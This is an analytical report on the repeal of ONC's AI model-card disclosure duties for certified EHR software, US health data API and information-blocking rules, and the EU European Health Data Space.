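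A widely reported 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost and used that as a measure of how sick the patient was. Black patients often had less access to care and so cost less, and the algorithm ranked them below white patients who were no sicker. The California Department of Justice cites the study to show why model cards matter, and a card that listed future cost as the predicted outcome might well have alerted a careful reader. But the rule would have required a card only if a certified vendor had supplied the algorithm as part of its EHR.

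Still, the rule covered a large part of the market without needing a new statute, since 79% of hospitals that used predictive models got at least some of them from their EHR vendor. Much less is known about the other two proportions in the earlier worked example, the share of disclosures that were complete and the share that buyers read.

### What 35 vendors published

The best evidence on how complete vendors' public risk management summaries are comes from *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements*, a preprint that covers 35 vendors. It examines their reporting on risk analysis, risk reduction, governance and the eight qualities from validity to privacy. The reports were often incomplete and varied widely in organisation and detail, yet all 35 vendors were certified as meeting the requirements. The preprint recommends a standard reporting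 format and stricter review by certifiers.

These results cover only the public summaries. Vendors may have filled in the 31 facts for their customers more carefully, since a paying hospital can complain about missing information, or less carefully, since outsiders could not see them. But both duties belonged to the same criterion, and the same certification bodies checked both. If the certifiers accepted incomplete public summaries, there is little reason to think they were stricter about cards that only customers could open.

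The threat of losing a certificate was therefore weaker in practice than on paper, because it depended on certifiers being willing to find fault, and they had few fixed standards to go by. A laboratory can check whether software retrieves the right drug code, but it is much harder to judge whether two sentences on "approaches to manage bias" are enough, especially since ONC left the format to the vendor. A False Claims Act case like the one against eClinicalWorks would also be hard to bring against a vendor whose certifier had seen a thin summary and passed it, because the vendor would not have hidden anything.

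### The repeal

ONC proposed to remove the disclosure and risk duties on 29 December 2025, almost exactly a year after they took effect. The proposal was part of a larger plan, HTI-5, to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven others. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 and left 39 untouched, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements it had proposed to delete, but still removed the AI disclosure and risk duties.

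ONC's proposal would keep the decision-support criterion in a revised form but delete the parts on source attributes and risk management, along with the duty to keep them current. Certified software would still have to let users choose and switch on predictive tools, but the vendor would no longer have to explain them.

The repeal may also have gone further than undoing the 2023 rule. Under requirements dating from 2012, vendors already had to disclose who developed and funded older, rule-based alerts and cite the research behind them. HTI-1 moved those duties into the same paragraphs as the new ones for AI, and Pennic lists both paragraphs among those that ONC removed. If ONC removed them whole, as it had proposed, vendors also no longer have to tell doctors who paid for an ordinary alert. In the Practice Fusion case, the most important fact was that a drug company had paid for an alert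 about opioids. The old duty did not prevent that scheme, though, and the Justice Department exposed it.

The AI duties end on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical AI blog. The date fits ONC's final rule, under which most changes take effect 60 days after publication on 28 October and a few on 1 January 2027. Vendors will by then have had the duties for four days short of two years.

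### ONC's reasons and the replies

Some of ONC's reasons were political. In HTI-1 it had cited two orders by President Biden, one on racial equity and one on safe AI. President Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025, and three days later ordered agencies to review actions they had taken under the AI order. In its proposal, ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, conceded that it had first proposed the duties more than six months before Biden's AI order, but argued for removing them anyway because they shared that order's aims. The California Department of Justice replied that courts require an agency to give its own reasons for changing a rule, even when a president has ordered the change.

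ONC also offered practical reasons, mainly that hardly anyone used the cards. Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read them. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute since the start of 2025.

A large majority of the comments ONC received on the AI change opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the main readers of the cards were the hospital staff who buy software, oversee AI and investigate safety problems. A nurse dealing with a sepsis alert at night probably won't stop to read about the training data, but a committee might read the card once before the hospital switches on the alert, and that reading could affect every patient who comes in afterwards. If so, counting how often clinicians open cards during care would miss almost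 all of the benefit.

But the point about committees doesn't fully answer ONC's statement, which included administrators, and nobody produced figures showing that committees read the cards. The California Department of Justice instead offered evidence of demand, saying that health providers had told its investigators they needed clear information from vendors. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, had surveyed its members in March 2025, and about 90% of the more than 150 who responded rated AI transparency as important. People who join a coalition on responsible AI are likely to say that, and their answers don't show that they read the cards.

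ONC is also partly responsible for the lack of evidence, because the rule did not require vendors to report how often customers opened the cards. Vendors could probably have counted this from their own systems, but they also wanted the duties to end. ONC could have asked for the numbers before deciding, which would at least have shown whether anyone opened the cards.

ONC's second reason was that the benefits had not appeared. In 2023 it had predicted that open information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, and it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis prediction alone. Two years later it had found no published research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. California replied that ONC had no evidence of failure either, and that ONC should improve the cards if some providers found them hard to use. That would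 have been reasonable for the problems found at the 35 vendors, which a standard format and stricter review would have addressed directly.

ONC's third reason was that the rule was unfair. The EHR Association, the vendors' trade body, had called it "simply unacceptable" that its members faced strict requirements while many other technology companies selling similar tools faced none. ONC accepted that it lacked the power to treat similar products alike. California answered that nearly every hospital uses certified software and that buyers treat the certificate as a sign of trustworthiness, so ONC's requirements influence the rest of the market. It warned against regulating by the "lowest common denominator".

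Unfairness of this kind is a drawback of regulating AI through an existing programme. The programme's boundary dates from 2009, when Congress had medical records in mind, and has no particular connection with which AI tools are risky. The rule could have given hospitals a small reason to buy from a start-up instead of their EHR vendor, if the start-up's product was cheaper because it needed no disclosure paperwork. It could also have favoured the EHR vendor, if hospitals preferred tools that came with disclosures. ONC did not show which happened. Removing the difference while keeping the duty to disclose would take a law covering all clinical AI or joint action by several agencies.

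The last reason was that the duties were costly and discouraged innovation. ONC estimated that all the changes in HTI-5, including those unrelated to AI, would together save $1.55 billion. This is roughly the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% a year. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule and said ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

One of the vendors' complaints, unrelated to disclosure, was that the rule required their software to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard list of health data, including items few tools would need, such as the type of a patient's phone number. ONC proposed to fix this by shortening the list, which it could have done while keeping the cards.

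California argued that ONC had counted the vendors' costs and ignored the hospitals'. Without a vendor-written card that every customer can read, each of the 95 organisations that were using Epic's newer sepsis model would have to ask for the same facts separately and check that the answers were complete. The state also argued that hospitals adopt AI more readily when they trust it. That is plausible, but California had no more data to support it than ONC had to show that the cards were holding innovation back. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) raised a similar worry about HTI-5 as a whole, warning that it could shift liability to physicians and add to the burdens of small, independent and rural practices.

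### What less than two years can prove

ONC proposed the repeal after 12 months, which was too soon for the kind of research it said was missing. Wong and colleagues, who studied a model that Epic released in 2022, finished collecting data in March 2025, analysed it that summer and published in February 2026. A study of whether model cards had changed hospitals' choices would have needed at least a year of purchases before analysis could begin. Even a very successful rule would probably have had no published evidence in its favour by December 2025.

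Measuring the effect on patients would take longer still, and the rule's wide coverage would make it harder. Adler-Milstein and Jha could estimate the effect of the federal EHR subsidies because some hospitals were not eligible for them. Nearly every hospital has a certified EHR, so there is no similar group of hospitals that the AI rule did not affect. A researcher could instead test whether hospitals dropped weak tools from EHR vendors more often than weak tools from other companies, which the rule did not cover. But the two kinds of tool differ in many other ways, including price and how hard they are to install.

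A year is long enough to see whether vendors fill in their reports, whether certifiers object when they don't, and how many people open the cards. The results from the 35 vendors are discouraging on the first two. The evidence is good enough to conclude that ONC wrote loose requirements and that its certifiers enforced them weakly, but not that telling hospitals about AI tools has no effect, because ONC never tried the rule with complete cards.

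The rule's short life is evidence that such rules may not last. ONC created the duties without a new statute and removed them the same way, ten months after proposing to and against the wishes of most commenters. Hospitals did not yet depend on the cards as they depend on certificates for their payments, so few stood to lose anything immediately. The rule probably also suffered because its duties began less than three weeks before a president with the opposite policy took office.

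### What still applies to AI in health records

ONC maintains that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The FDA reviews medical devices, including some software, before companies can sell them. But many of the decision tools inside EHRs fall outside that review, as Nonalgorithmic points out. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports a clinician's decision if it meets certain conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA relaxed its approach further in January 2026, when it said in guidance that it would generally not enforce device requirements for some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate.

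The exemption still gives vendors a reason to explain their tools, because a vendor that wants to avoid FDA review has to give doctors enough information to judge a recommendation for themselves. This incentive is narrower than the 2023 rule, since it applies only to tools that would otherwise count as devices, and a tool that predicts missed appointments would not. But it applies to start-ups as well as EHR vendors, which answers the complaint about unfairness. The FDA is still working out what to do about newer products. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 on the risks and promise of generative AI in patient care.

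The nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. The rule covers tools from any supplier, certified or not. But a tool that misses sepsis equally often in every group does not discriminate, so the rule gives hospitals no reason to fix it.

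The hospital's duty also outlasts the vendor's duty to help. Under HTI-1, a hospital could look at the card to see whether a tool used a patient's race. The California Department of Justice argues that compliance with Section 1557 will now be much harder. A hospital can say it made a reasonable effort by asking the vendor, but that will not help its patients if the vendor declines to answer.

Hospitals can still require vendors to disclose the 31 facts by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all of them into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. That could work well for a large hospital group, and other customers might benefit if the vendor then decided to produce one model card for everyone. A small rural hospital has much less bargaining power. Three companies (Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH) supply most American EHRs, and changing supplier means replacing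 the whole records system, so a threat to leave over a missing model card would not be very convincing.

A contract can also give a buyer records of what the tool did, which are better than a model card. Medicare is running a trial in six states called WISeR, in which AI companies help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare demanded corrections from four of the six companies in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers then approved more than half of the rest, which raised the total to 84%. These numbers would not be in a model card. Medicare had them because it checked results as they came in, although it did not publish them.

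Many hospitals now have someone who could do this sort of checking. In a December 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, an organisation for health technology executives, 84% of responding organisations had an AI governance committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*. Organisations with a committee may have been more likely to respond. Committees also vary in what they can do, and the survey did not show how many test models on their own patients. In June 2026, four months before the repeal, the health department reported that the health sector wanted help with evaluating AI tools, according to Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*.

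Voluntary standards offer some of that help. In September 2025 CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published guidance on responsible use of AI that includes continuing quality monitoring and checks for bias. CHAI also has its own model card, which the California Department of Justice reports is used by 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. This is good evidence that some large buyers want such information and are willing to work for it. But these systems cover a small part of the country, and most of them have the staff to test AI tools themselves.

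Vendors with strong test results have good reason to publish a voluntary card, but those with poor results can choose not to, and a buyer who notices may infer why. HTI-1 required a vendor that had not tested its sepsis alert on outside patients to say so in writing, where a hospital's committee could find it. From 28 December the committee will have to ask the vendor whether it did that testing.

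## Mandated health data APIs and access by AI tools

ONC repealed the AI disclosure requirements in 2026, but the same certification still requires vendors to let other companies' software read patients' records. The disclosure rule set a condition for AI tools, while the access rule gives more companies the data they need to build them. Access requirements have had steadier political support. The first Trump administration wrote the main ones in 2020, Biden's officials complained that vendors were breaking them, and the second Trump administration began to enforce them.

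### How an app gets a patient's blood test results

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is a standard format and API for exchanging health data, maintained by HL7. It divides a medical record into small units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a prescription, so a program can request only the items it needs. An older format, described in ONC's *Health IT Playbook*, sends a summary of the patient's care as a single document.

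Suppose, as an invented example, that a patient wants a diabetes app to read her blood test results from her hospital.

1. The app's developer registers with the hospital's EHR vendor, which gives the app an identifier.
2. The patient picks her hospital in the app, and the app sends her to the hospital's own login page, so the app never sees her password.
3. The page lists the kinds of data the app wants, and she approves laboratory results only.
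4. The hospital's server gives the app a token, a temporary digital pass that works for her laboratory results and nothing else.
5. The app sends the token with this request:

`GET /Observation?patient=1234&category=laboratory&date=ge2026-01-01`

The request asks for patient 1234's laboratory results from 1 January 2026 onwards. The server checks the token and returns a list of results. One result might contain these fields.

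| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| status | final | The laboratory has confirmed the result |
| code | 4548-4 | Haemoglobin A1c, a measure of blood sugar over about three months |
| subject | Patient/1234 | Whose result it is |
| effectiveDateTime | 2026-11-03 | The date of the test |
| valueQuantity | 7.2% | The result |

LOINC is an international list of laboratory tests and their codes. One hospital may label a test "HbA1c" on its screens and another "glycated Hb", but both send the LOINC code 4548-4. A developer can therefore write one program for many hospitals, and can combine their results to train a model without first working out what each hospital calls its tests.

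Either the patient or the hospital can authorise access. The hospital approves the outside tools that doctors open from inside the EHR, and such a tool can usually see what the doctor using it can see. A hospital can also authorise a program to collect data on a whole group of patients without anyone logging in each time. ONC's *Developer Roundtable* (2026) gives the certification criterion's title as a standardised API "for patient and population services", so the criterion covers group access too. Group access is the most useful kind for training a model or testing one on a hospital's own patients.

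### The core data set and the API condition

A standard API is of little use if each vendor decides which data to share through it. ONC therefore publishes the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), a list of data that certified software must be able to share. It includes medications, allergies, vital signs, laboratory results, doctors' notes and basic facts about the patient. ONC's *HTI-1 At-a-Glance Fact Sheet* (2023) names version 3 as the new baseline. Vendors had until the end of 2025 to upgrade the software affected by HTI-1, but a lapse in government funding disrupted certification, and ONC extended the deadline to 1 March 2026.

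The list leaves out much data that an AI developer might want. It includes the written report on an X-ray but not the image, and it omits the continuous signal from a bedside heart monitor. It therefore covers most of what a company needs to summarise notes but is little help to one building software to read scans.

The legal basis is the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which required vendors, as a condition of certification, to publish APIs that let others obtain health information "without special effort". ONC's 2020 rule turned this into specific duties. Vendors had to publish their terms and treat competing apps alike. They could charge hospitals for setting up and running the API, but could charge an app's developer only for optional extra services. They had ten business days to check that a developer was genuine and five more to register the app.

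### The ban on information blocking

The Cures Act also banned "information blocking". ONC's *Enforcement Alert* (2025) defines this as a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires the practice or an official exception covers it. A vendor that took six months to register a competitor's app, for example, would need an exception that covered the delay.

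The ban covers much more data than the API does. Since October 2022 it has applied to nearly all the electronic information that a provider holds and uses to make decisions about a patient, according to Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026). A hospital or vendor may therefore have to share data that the API does not carry, though it can send the data another way if the requested method isn't feasible.

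The penalties depend on who did the blocking and what they knew.

| Who | What they must have known | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors of certified software | They knew, or should have known, that the practice was likely to interfere | Up to $1 million per violation; loss of the certificate; a ban from certification |
| Health information exchanges and networks | The same | Up to $1 million per violation |
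| Hospitals | They knew that the practice was unreasonable and likely to interfere | Smaller increases in Medicare payments |
| Clinicians | The same | A zero for one part of the score that affects their Medicare payments |
| Groups that share savings with Medicare | The same | Exclusion from the savings programme for at least a year |

An AI start-up with no certified product is not in the table unless it also runs an exchange. It can demand data from Epic, but the ban gives Epic no right to the data the start-up collects. Vendors complained of the reverse unfairness under the AI disclosure rule.

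The rule's exceptions cover reasonable fees, refusals of infeasible requests, and practices that protect privacy, security or patients' safety. A practice that meets no exception is not automatically a violation, because the health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which imposes the fines, considers all the circumstances. This is fairer to a hospital that acted in good faith, but it makes it harder for a small company to predict whether a complaint will succeed.

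### Ten years from ban to enforcement

The information blocking regulations took effect in April 2021, when not blocking information also became a condition of certification, according to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile. OIG could not fine vendors until September 2023, and penalties for hospitals and doctors followed in 2024.

In October 2024 Micky Tripathi, then the head of ONC, wrote that the office was "highly concerned" about reports that API developers were breaking the rules, according to the law firm McDermott's *Is Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon?* (2024). That December another ONC official described continuing reports from app developers and health providers in "App Registration, Delay No More", on ONC's *Information Blocking* page. API developers can easily obstruct a competitor by delaying its registration, since the delay looks much like ordinary bureaucracy.

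The Trump administration announced in September 2025 that it would put more resources into enforcing the ban on information blocking. In February 2026, ONC said it had begun sending letters of nonconformity to some EHR vendors over the performance of their APIs and possible information blocking. Healthcare Dive described these notices as the first potential enforcement action in the nearly ten years since Congress passed the ban. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, users had by then filed nearly 1,600 complaints through ONC's portal.

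A letter only starts a long process. The vendor can reply that it is following the rules, and if ONC disagrees, the usual correction plan comes before the software can lose its certificate. Thomas Keane, who now heads ONC, told a conference in March 2026 that the office was working with Medicare to withhold incentive payments linked to software that loses its certificate. Those payments go to the vendor's customers, so hospitals could again lose money because of what their supplier did.

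The fines could be larger because, as Keane pointed out, the law doesn't define an "instance" of information blocking. If each delayed app counted as one, a vendor that delayed 40 apps could owe up to $40 million, and if each affected patient counted, there would be almost no limit. But the maximum fine deters a company only if it expects to be fined. According to McDermott's *Information Blocking Archives*, OIG had investigations under way in early 2026 and would not say when it would act.

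By October 2026, regulators were receiving thousands of information blocking claims (Reynolds, 2026, *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it*). Blocking may have become more common, or people may have started to think complaining was worthwhile. ONC's finding that fewer health information exchanges were reporting the problem favours the second explanation, although some companies might still be blocking information often (Olsen, 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*). Neither figure is a count of proven violations.

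### How much people use the data

The clearest growth has been in exchange between health organisations. The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a federal set of rules that lets separate health networks answer one another's requests, went live in late 2023. Nearly 500 million records had passed through it by February 2026, and about 1 billion by June, when ONC hired a contractor to oversee compliance with TEFCA's rules (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*).

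These totals show that very large numbers of records now move between institutions, but they don't measure how often apps use the FHIR API that vendors must provide. Patients seem to have taken up outside apps slowly. According to ONC's analysis of a national survey, about three in five Americans in 2022 had been offered online access to their records and had used it, but very few used an app to combine records from several providers. Patients won't go through the steps to connect an outside app unless it is much more useful than the hospital's own portal.

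Better figures on apps should come from the vendors. HTI-1 required them to report statistics on how people use their products, but in April 2025 ONC said it would enforce only one of these measures, the use of FHIR in apps, which was a sensible one to keep. Even complete figures on how often apps request data would not show how many developers gave up during registration.

It is also hard to tell how much apps pay. Under ONC's December 2025 guidance, a company generally can't claim the exception for reasonable fees if it makes access depend on a share of revenue or a royalty. Some companies had probably been asking for such terms, since ONC saw a need to address them, but the guidance does not show how common they were.

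### What decides whether an AI tool gets in

The first obstacle for an AI tool is that the required API lets software read records but seldom change them. A program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note can use the API to look up the patient's medications and past diagnoses. But the mandate does not generally require the vendor to let the program save the finished note in the record, so its maker needs a commercial agreement with the vendor, or the doctor has to copy and paste the note. Similarly, an outside company's sepsis alert can calculate a risk score from the API's data but still needs a way to display it on the nurse's screen.

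The next obstacle is approval, which works differently for different kinds of tools. A patient's consent is enough to connect an app to her own record. The vendor checks whether the developer is genuine, but not whether the app gives good advice. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, generally stops protecting the data once they reach such an app. For tools that staff use, each hospital decides what to approve and can review them as closely as it likes, but a company that sells to 200 hospitals may have to pass 200 reviews.

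The third obstacle is that the vendor often sells a rival product. Epic has its own AI assistants, called Emmie, Art and Penny, and a tool called Agent Factory for hospitals to build others. In October 2026 it launched Connectors, which lets these assistants look up information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). This is useful to hospitals, which want their systems to work together. It also means that Epic's assistant deals with the doctor or patient, while the other company's software supplies that assistant with information and functions.

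An API mandate can do little about the advantage of Epic's own assistants, which are already on the screen, need no registration and don't have to wait for a standard to cover the data they use. In December 2025 the Texas attorney general sued Epic, alleging that it monopolises the EHR market (Landi 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*). But hospitals may also prefer a vendor's AI simply because it works with the records system from the first day and they have only one company to call when it breaks.

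### Epic and the health networks

In January 2026 Epic and several health systems sued Health Gorilla, a company that connects health organisations to national record-sharing networks, and some of the firms that had obtained records through it. Members of these networks normally answer a request for records automatically if the requester says it is treating the patient. Epic alleged that some firms had falsely claimed to be treating patients and then profited from their records. Health Gorilla denied the allegations.

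Later events supported both sides. One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted to improper record sharing, according to Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability*. Epic had accused another, SelfRx, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. SelfRx, which helps people manage chronic conditions, said it did not know who had taken them, and Epic dropped its claims (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). GuardDog's admission shows that Epic had reason to worry about abuse. The SelfRx episode suggests that the networks could not always tell who was behind a request, which is a reason both for stricter identity checks and for care in making accusations.

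Particle Health, which retrieves patient records for other companies, sued Epic in 2024 after Epic stopped answering requests from some of Particle's customers. Epic said these customers had claimed to be treating patients when they wanted the records for other purposes. Particle said Epic was protecting its own product for health insurers from a competitor. In September 2025 a federal judge found the main antitrust claims plausible enough to proceed, but did not decide whether they were true.

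A vendor can have a good privacy reason to refuse a request and also gain commercially from refusing it. Companies that hold records can always give a privacy reason, so the ban on information blocking depends on someone investigating individual refusals, which may take longer than a start-up can wait. The cases matter to AI developers even when they don't involve AI. A company that wants records to train a model is not treating the patients, so it can't honestly use the networks' automatic route and has to get the data from hospitals or patients.

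### AI agents that use the screen

An AI agent can avoid the API's limits by using the EHR as a person would. The hospital gives it a login, and it reads the screen, clicks and types. Hospitals have used a simpler form of this, robotic process automation, for repetitive office work, but its scripts follow the same steps every time. An agent built on a language model can decide what to do next when a screen looks unfamiliar.

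To request an insurer's approval for a knee operation, an AI agent opens the patient's chart, finds the doctor's note and the scan report, fills in the insurer's form, and records the request in the EHR. It could read the chart through the required API but probably couldn't record the request that way. If it works through the EHR's screen instead, it can do anything its login permits.

Vendors have reasons to object to outside AI agents. An agent that uses a nurse's login can change whatever the nurse can change, and it can open thousands of charts overnight. The system's log may show the nurse's name for actions the agent took. Heavy automated use could also slow the software down for everyone else. These are good arguments for giving agents their own identified accounts with narrow permissions, but they don't justify banning every agent except the vendor's own.

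### What HTI-5 proposed and what ONC put off

The HTI-5 proposal of December 2025 would have favored AI agents and narrowed the exceptions that let a vendor or hospital refuse a request. The table lists ONC's five proposed changes and the likely effect of each on an outside AI tool.

| Proposed change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Define "access" and "use" to include automated means, such as autonomous AI systems | A vendor that blocked a hospital's agent would need an exception, such as security, to justify it |
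| Delete a condition that excuses refusals when an outside party asks to change records | Vendors would find it harder to refuse an AI company that wants to write to the record |
| Revise or delete a condition that excuses refusals after the holder has offered other ways to share | Offering inconvenient alternatives would no longer be a safe way to say no |
| State that contracts above market rates, or with unconscionable or take-it-or-leave-it terms, get no protection | A start-up could challenge an expensive licence |
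| Delete an exception for sharing through TEFCA | A holder could no longer insist on the national network when the requester wanted another route |

The change to the definitions had the widest reach. Reed Smith, a law firm, describes it as a clarification, and National Law Review notes that ONC meant it to cover both robotic process automation and agentic AI. ONC's December 2025 guidance had already warned companies to look carefully at any delay or restriction they placed on automated access. If the existing ban covers agents anyway, the new wording would mostly have settled arguments about whether it does. But guidance is easier to dispute than a regulation, so a vendor might well challenge it.

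EHR vendors strongly opposed these changes, according to Innovaccer's *HTI-5 and the Future of Health Data Infrastructure*. It says they argued that the new duties were not really deregulation, that ONC had not properly estimated the costs, and that developers needed to be able to limit which technologies used their systems and on what terms. Innovaccer sells data and AI software to health providers and wants easier access, so it is not a neutral source. The vendors' first objection is fair, because ONC had presented HTI-5 as a way to reduce their burdens, and making it harder for them to refuse requests adds to those burdens, even if it benefits others.

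The final rule of October 2026 postponed these changes, though ONC can still adopt them later. The EHR Association said that ONC had taken its concerns seriously and wanted to allow more time. For now the exceptions remain as they were, including the one for outside parties that want to change records. The rule also ended vendors' duty to explain their AI, and the postponed changes would have made it easier for competitors to offer an alternative.

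### Rebuilding the certificate around FHIR

ONC's longer-term plan still favours access. In the final rule, ONC says removing older criteria will make room for new requirements based on FHIR. It intends to prioritise APIs that work better with automation, carry more kinds of data and "move beyond read-only interactions". The last would matter most to AI companies, because their tools could then put drafted notes into the record.

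ONC also expects developers to combine FHIR with newer standards and names the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects language models to outside data and tools. ONC cites the Cures Act's reference to APIs "or successor technology or standards", which suggests that it sees room to require something newer than FHIR without new legislation. The rule does not yet do so. ONC concedes that FHIR needs more work for some uses, and new requirements will need another round of proposals and comments.

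Meanwhile, ONC is funding some of the groundwork. A funding notice in Health IT Answers' *What's Happening at the ONC* (2026) invited projects on agentic AI in clinical care and on Lantern, ONC's system for monitoring APIs. Lantern runs automated checks, and ONC wants to add reports from the people who use the APIs. These reports could fill a gap, because automated checks can test whether a hospital's API responds but cannot detect that a vendor has ignored a developer's request for access for months.

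### Access without a test of quality

Certification gives the mandate wide coverage, and the mandate has proved more durable than the AI disclosure duties attached to the same certificate. Congress wrote the API condition and the ban on information blocking into law, so a new head of ONC can weaken them but can't repeal them. Unlike the model cards, they also have a constituency, since app developers and data companies would lose business if access disappeared.

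Mandated health data APIs influence AI mainly by affecting who can build a tool and which data the tool can use. Developers will find it easiest to build products from data in the core data set, such as medications, notes and laboratory results. If ONC adds a type of data to that set, it will probably encourage AI tools that use that data, even if no one has decided that those tools are a good idea.

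The mandate does not require tools to be accurate. Prescriptions are part of the core data set, so a start-up could obtain them through the required API and build a sepsis alert that relies on antibiotic orders, the suspected flaw in Epic's first version. The product would still comply with every access rule. The rules also limit how far vendors can check quality, since a vendor that refused to connect a patient's chosen app because it thought the app gave poor advice would risk an information-blocking complaint.

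Easier access may still improve AI indirectly, because a standard way to extract data on a group of patients makes the local testing that Wong and colleagues recommended cheaper. A hospital could run Epic's alert and two competitors on the same 10,000 past stays and buy whichever did best. That would put pressure on vendors of weak products, including Epic. But hospitals would need staff to run the comparison and vendors willing to let outsiders test their models, and the API mandate provides neither.

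## Product rules and data permits in the European Health Data Space

The American mandate gives AI developers access to patients' records without setting any standard for what they build. The European Union combines access with conditions in *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS). The law regulates AI's inputs in two ways. It prohibits the sale of EHR systems that cannot exchange records in a common European format, and it lets companies with a permit from a public body reuse patients' records, including to train AI. The main duties start in March 2029, so nobody yet knows how well either part works.

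### Rules for the software

*Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), from the European Commission's health department (DG SANTE), explains which products count as electronic health record (EHR) systems. They include a hospital's main records system, a pharmacy's prescription software and an app through which patients read their official records, but not a program that only books appointments.

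Every EHR system must contain two software components. The interoperability component imports and exports records in the European electronic health record exchange format, which will serve much the same purpose as FHIR in the United States. The format covers patient summaries, prescriptions, dispensations (records that a pharmacy has supplied a medicine), medical images, test results and discharge reports. The logging component records who opened which patient's data, when, and what kind of data they saw. Hospitals must be able to send and receive records in the European format, but they can do so without replacing their existing systems, for instance by adding a converter.

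The manufacturer assesses its own product. It tests the two components with automated software that the Commission develops and national governments operate. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its legal requirements) and enters the product in a public database. If the product fails the test, the manufacturer can try again, and has to show the authorities only the report of the successful test.

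Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker than the American system of outside testing, but it may be vulnerable to the kind of cheating alleged against eClinicalWorks. The Commission will publish the testing software as open source, so manufacturers can study the test in advance. Changing the test records for each test would make cheating harder, and the Commission could still require this in the specifications.

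National market surveillance authorities can check products after they go on sale. They can demand the technical file within 30 days, ask for source code if they need it, and ban or recall a product whose maker does not fix a fault. Unlike American certification, the European rules are compulsory for vendors, so they do not depend on a subsidy to reach most of the market. But authorities will probably be as reluctant as ONC to withdraw a product that hospitals use every day.

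### Medical devices and AI that connect to the record

Makers of medical devices have to meet the same requirements if they claim their products work with the two components. So do providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category in the EU's AI Act for systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. They must prove that they comply, but DG SANTE says they need not use the official testing environment.

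A company selling a sepsis alert would therefore have to show that the alert can handle records in the European format and log access to them. Medical device law and the AI Act cover the alert's accuracy. A company that doesn't claim compatibility avoids the EHDS requirements, but hospitals may not want a tool that doesn't work with their records.

The product rules may help AI developers more than they restrict them. An EHR system that stores records must offer an interface for exporting data in the European format and must also be able to receive data. An AI tool that drafts discharge reports might therefore be able to send them straight into the hospital's system, depending on the detailed specifications and on which tools the hospital authorises. The American mandate does not generally require vendors to allow this.

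Governments can't block a compliant product because of the two components, but they can add national requirements for other parts of an EHR system and set conditions for buying one with public money. A country could probably use these powers to require something like ONC's model cards, as long as this did not conflict with the AI Act. If many countries did so, vendors would again face the differing national rules that the EHDS was meant to reduce.

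In a separate effort to simplify EU law, the Commission has proposed changes to medical device law, partly so that a device containing AI needs only one application and one assessment. DG SANTE warned in March 2026 that the EHDS might have to change as a result. The practical effect on compatibility could be small, because the EHDS sets the same requirements for medical devices and for other high-risk AI.

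### One application from start to finish

The second part of the law concerns secondary use, which *Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments relating to the secondary use* (2024) defines as reusing health data for purposes other than the original one. Suppose a Danish company wants 200,000 chest X-rays and the matching diagnoses from hospitals in Denmark and Spain to train a model that detects lung cancer.

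1. The company searches national catalogues in which hospitals and other data holders must describe their datasets. Holders will write the descriptions in a common form called HealthDCAT-AP, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU laws.
2. It sends one application to Denmark's health data access body, the public authority that issues permits, and the system forwards it to Spain's. The application names the staff who will use the data and sets out the purpose, the expected benefit, the safeguards and the computing power needed. It must also explain why anonymous data would not be enough.
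3. Each body decides on the data from its own country, so the company can't get Spanish records by finding a more lenient authority elsewhere. The body checks that the purpose is allowed, that the company needs the data, and that it has the expertise to use them properly.
4. The hospitals hand over the records, and they or the access body replace names and other identifiers with codes.
5. The company's staff train the model in a secure processing environment, a computer system that logs their activity and does not let them copy patients' records out. The Commission can host the Danish and Spanish data together if both countries ask.
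6. The company asks to download the trained model, and the access body checks that the download contains no personal data.
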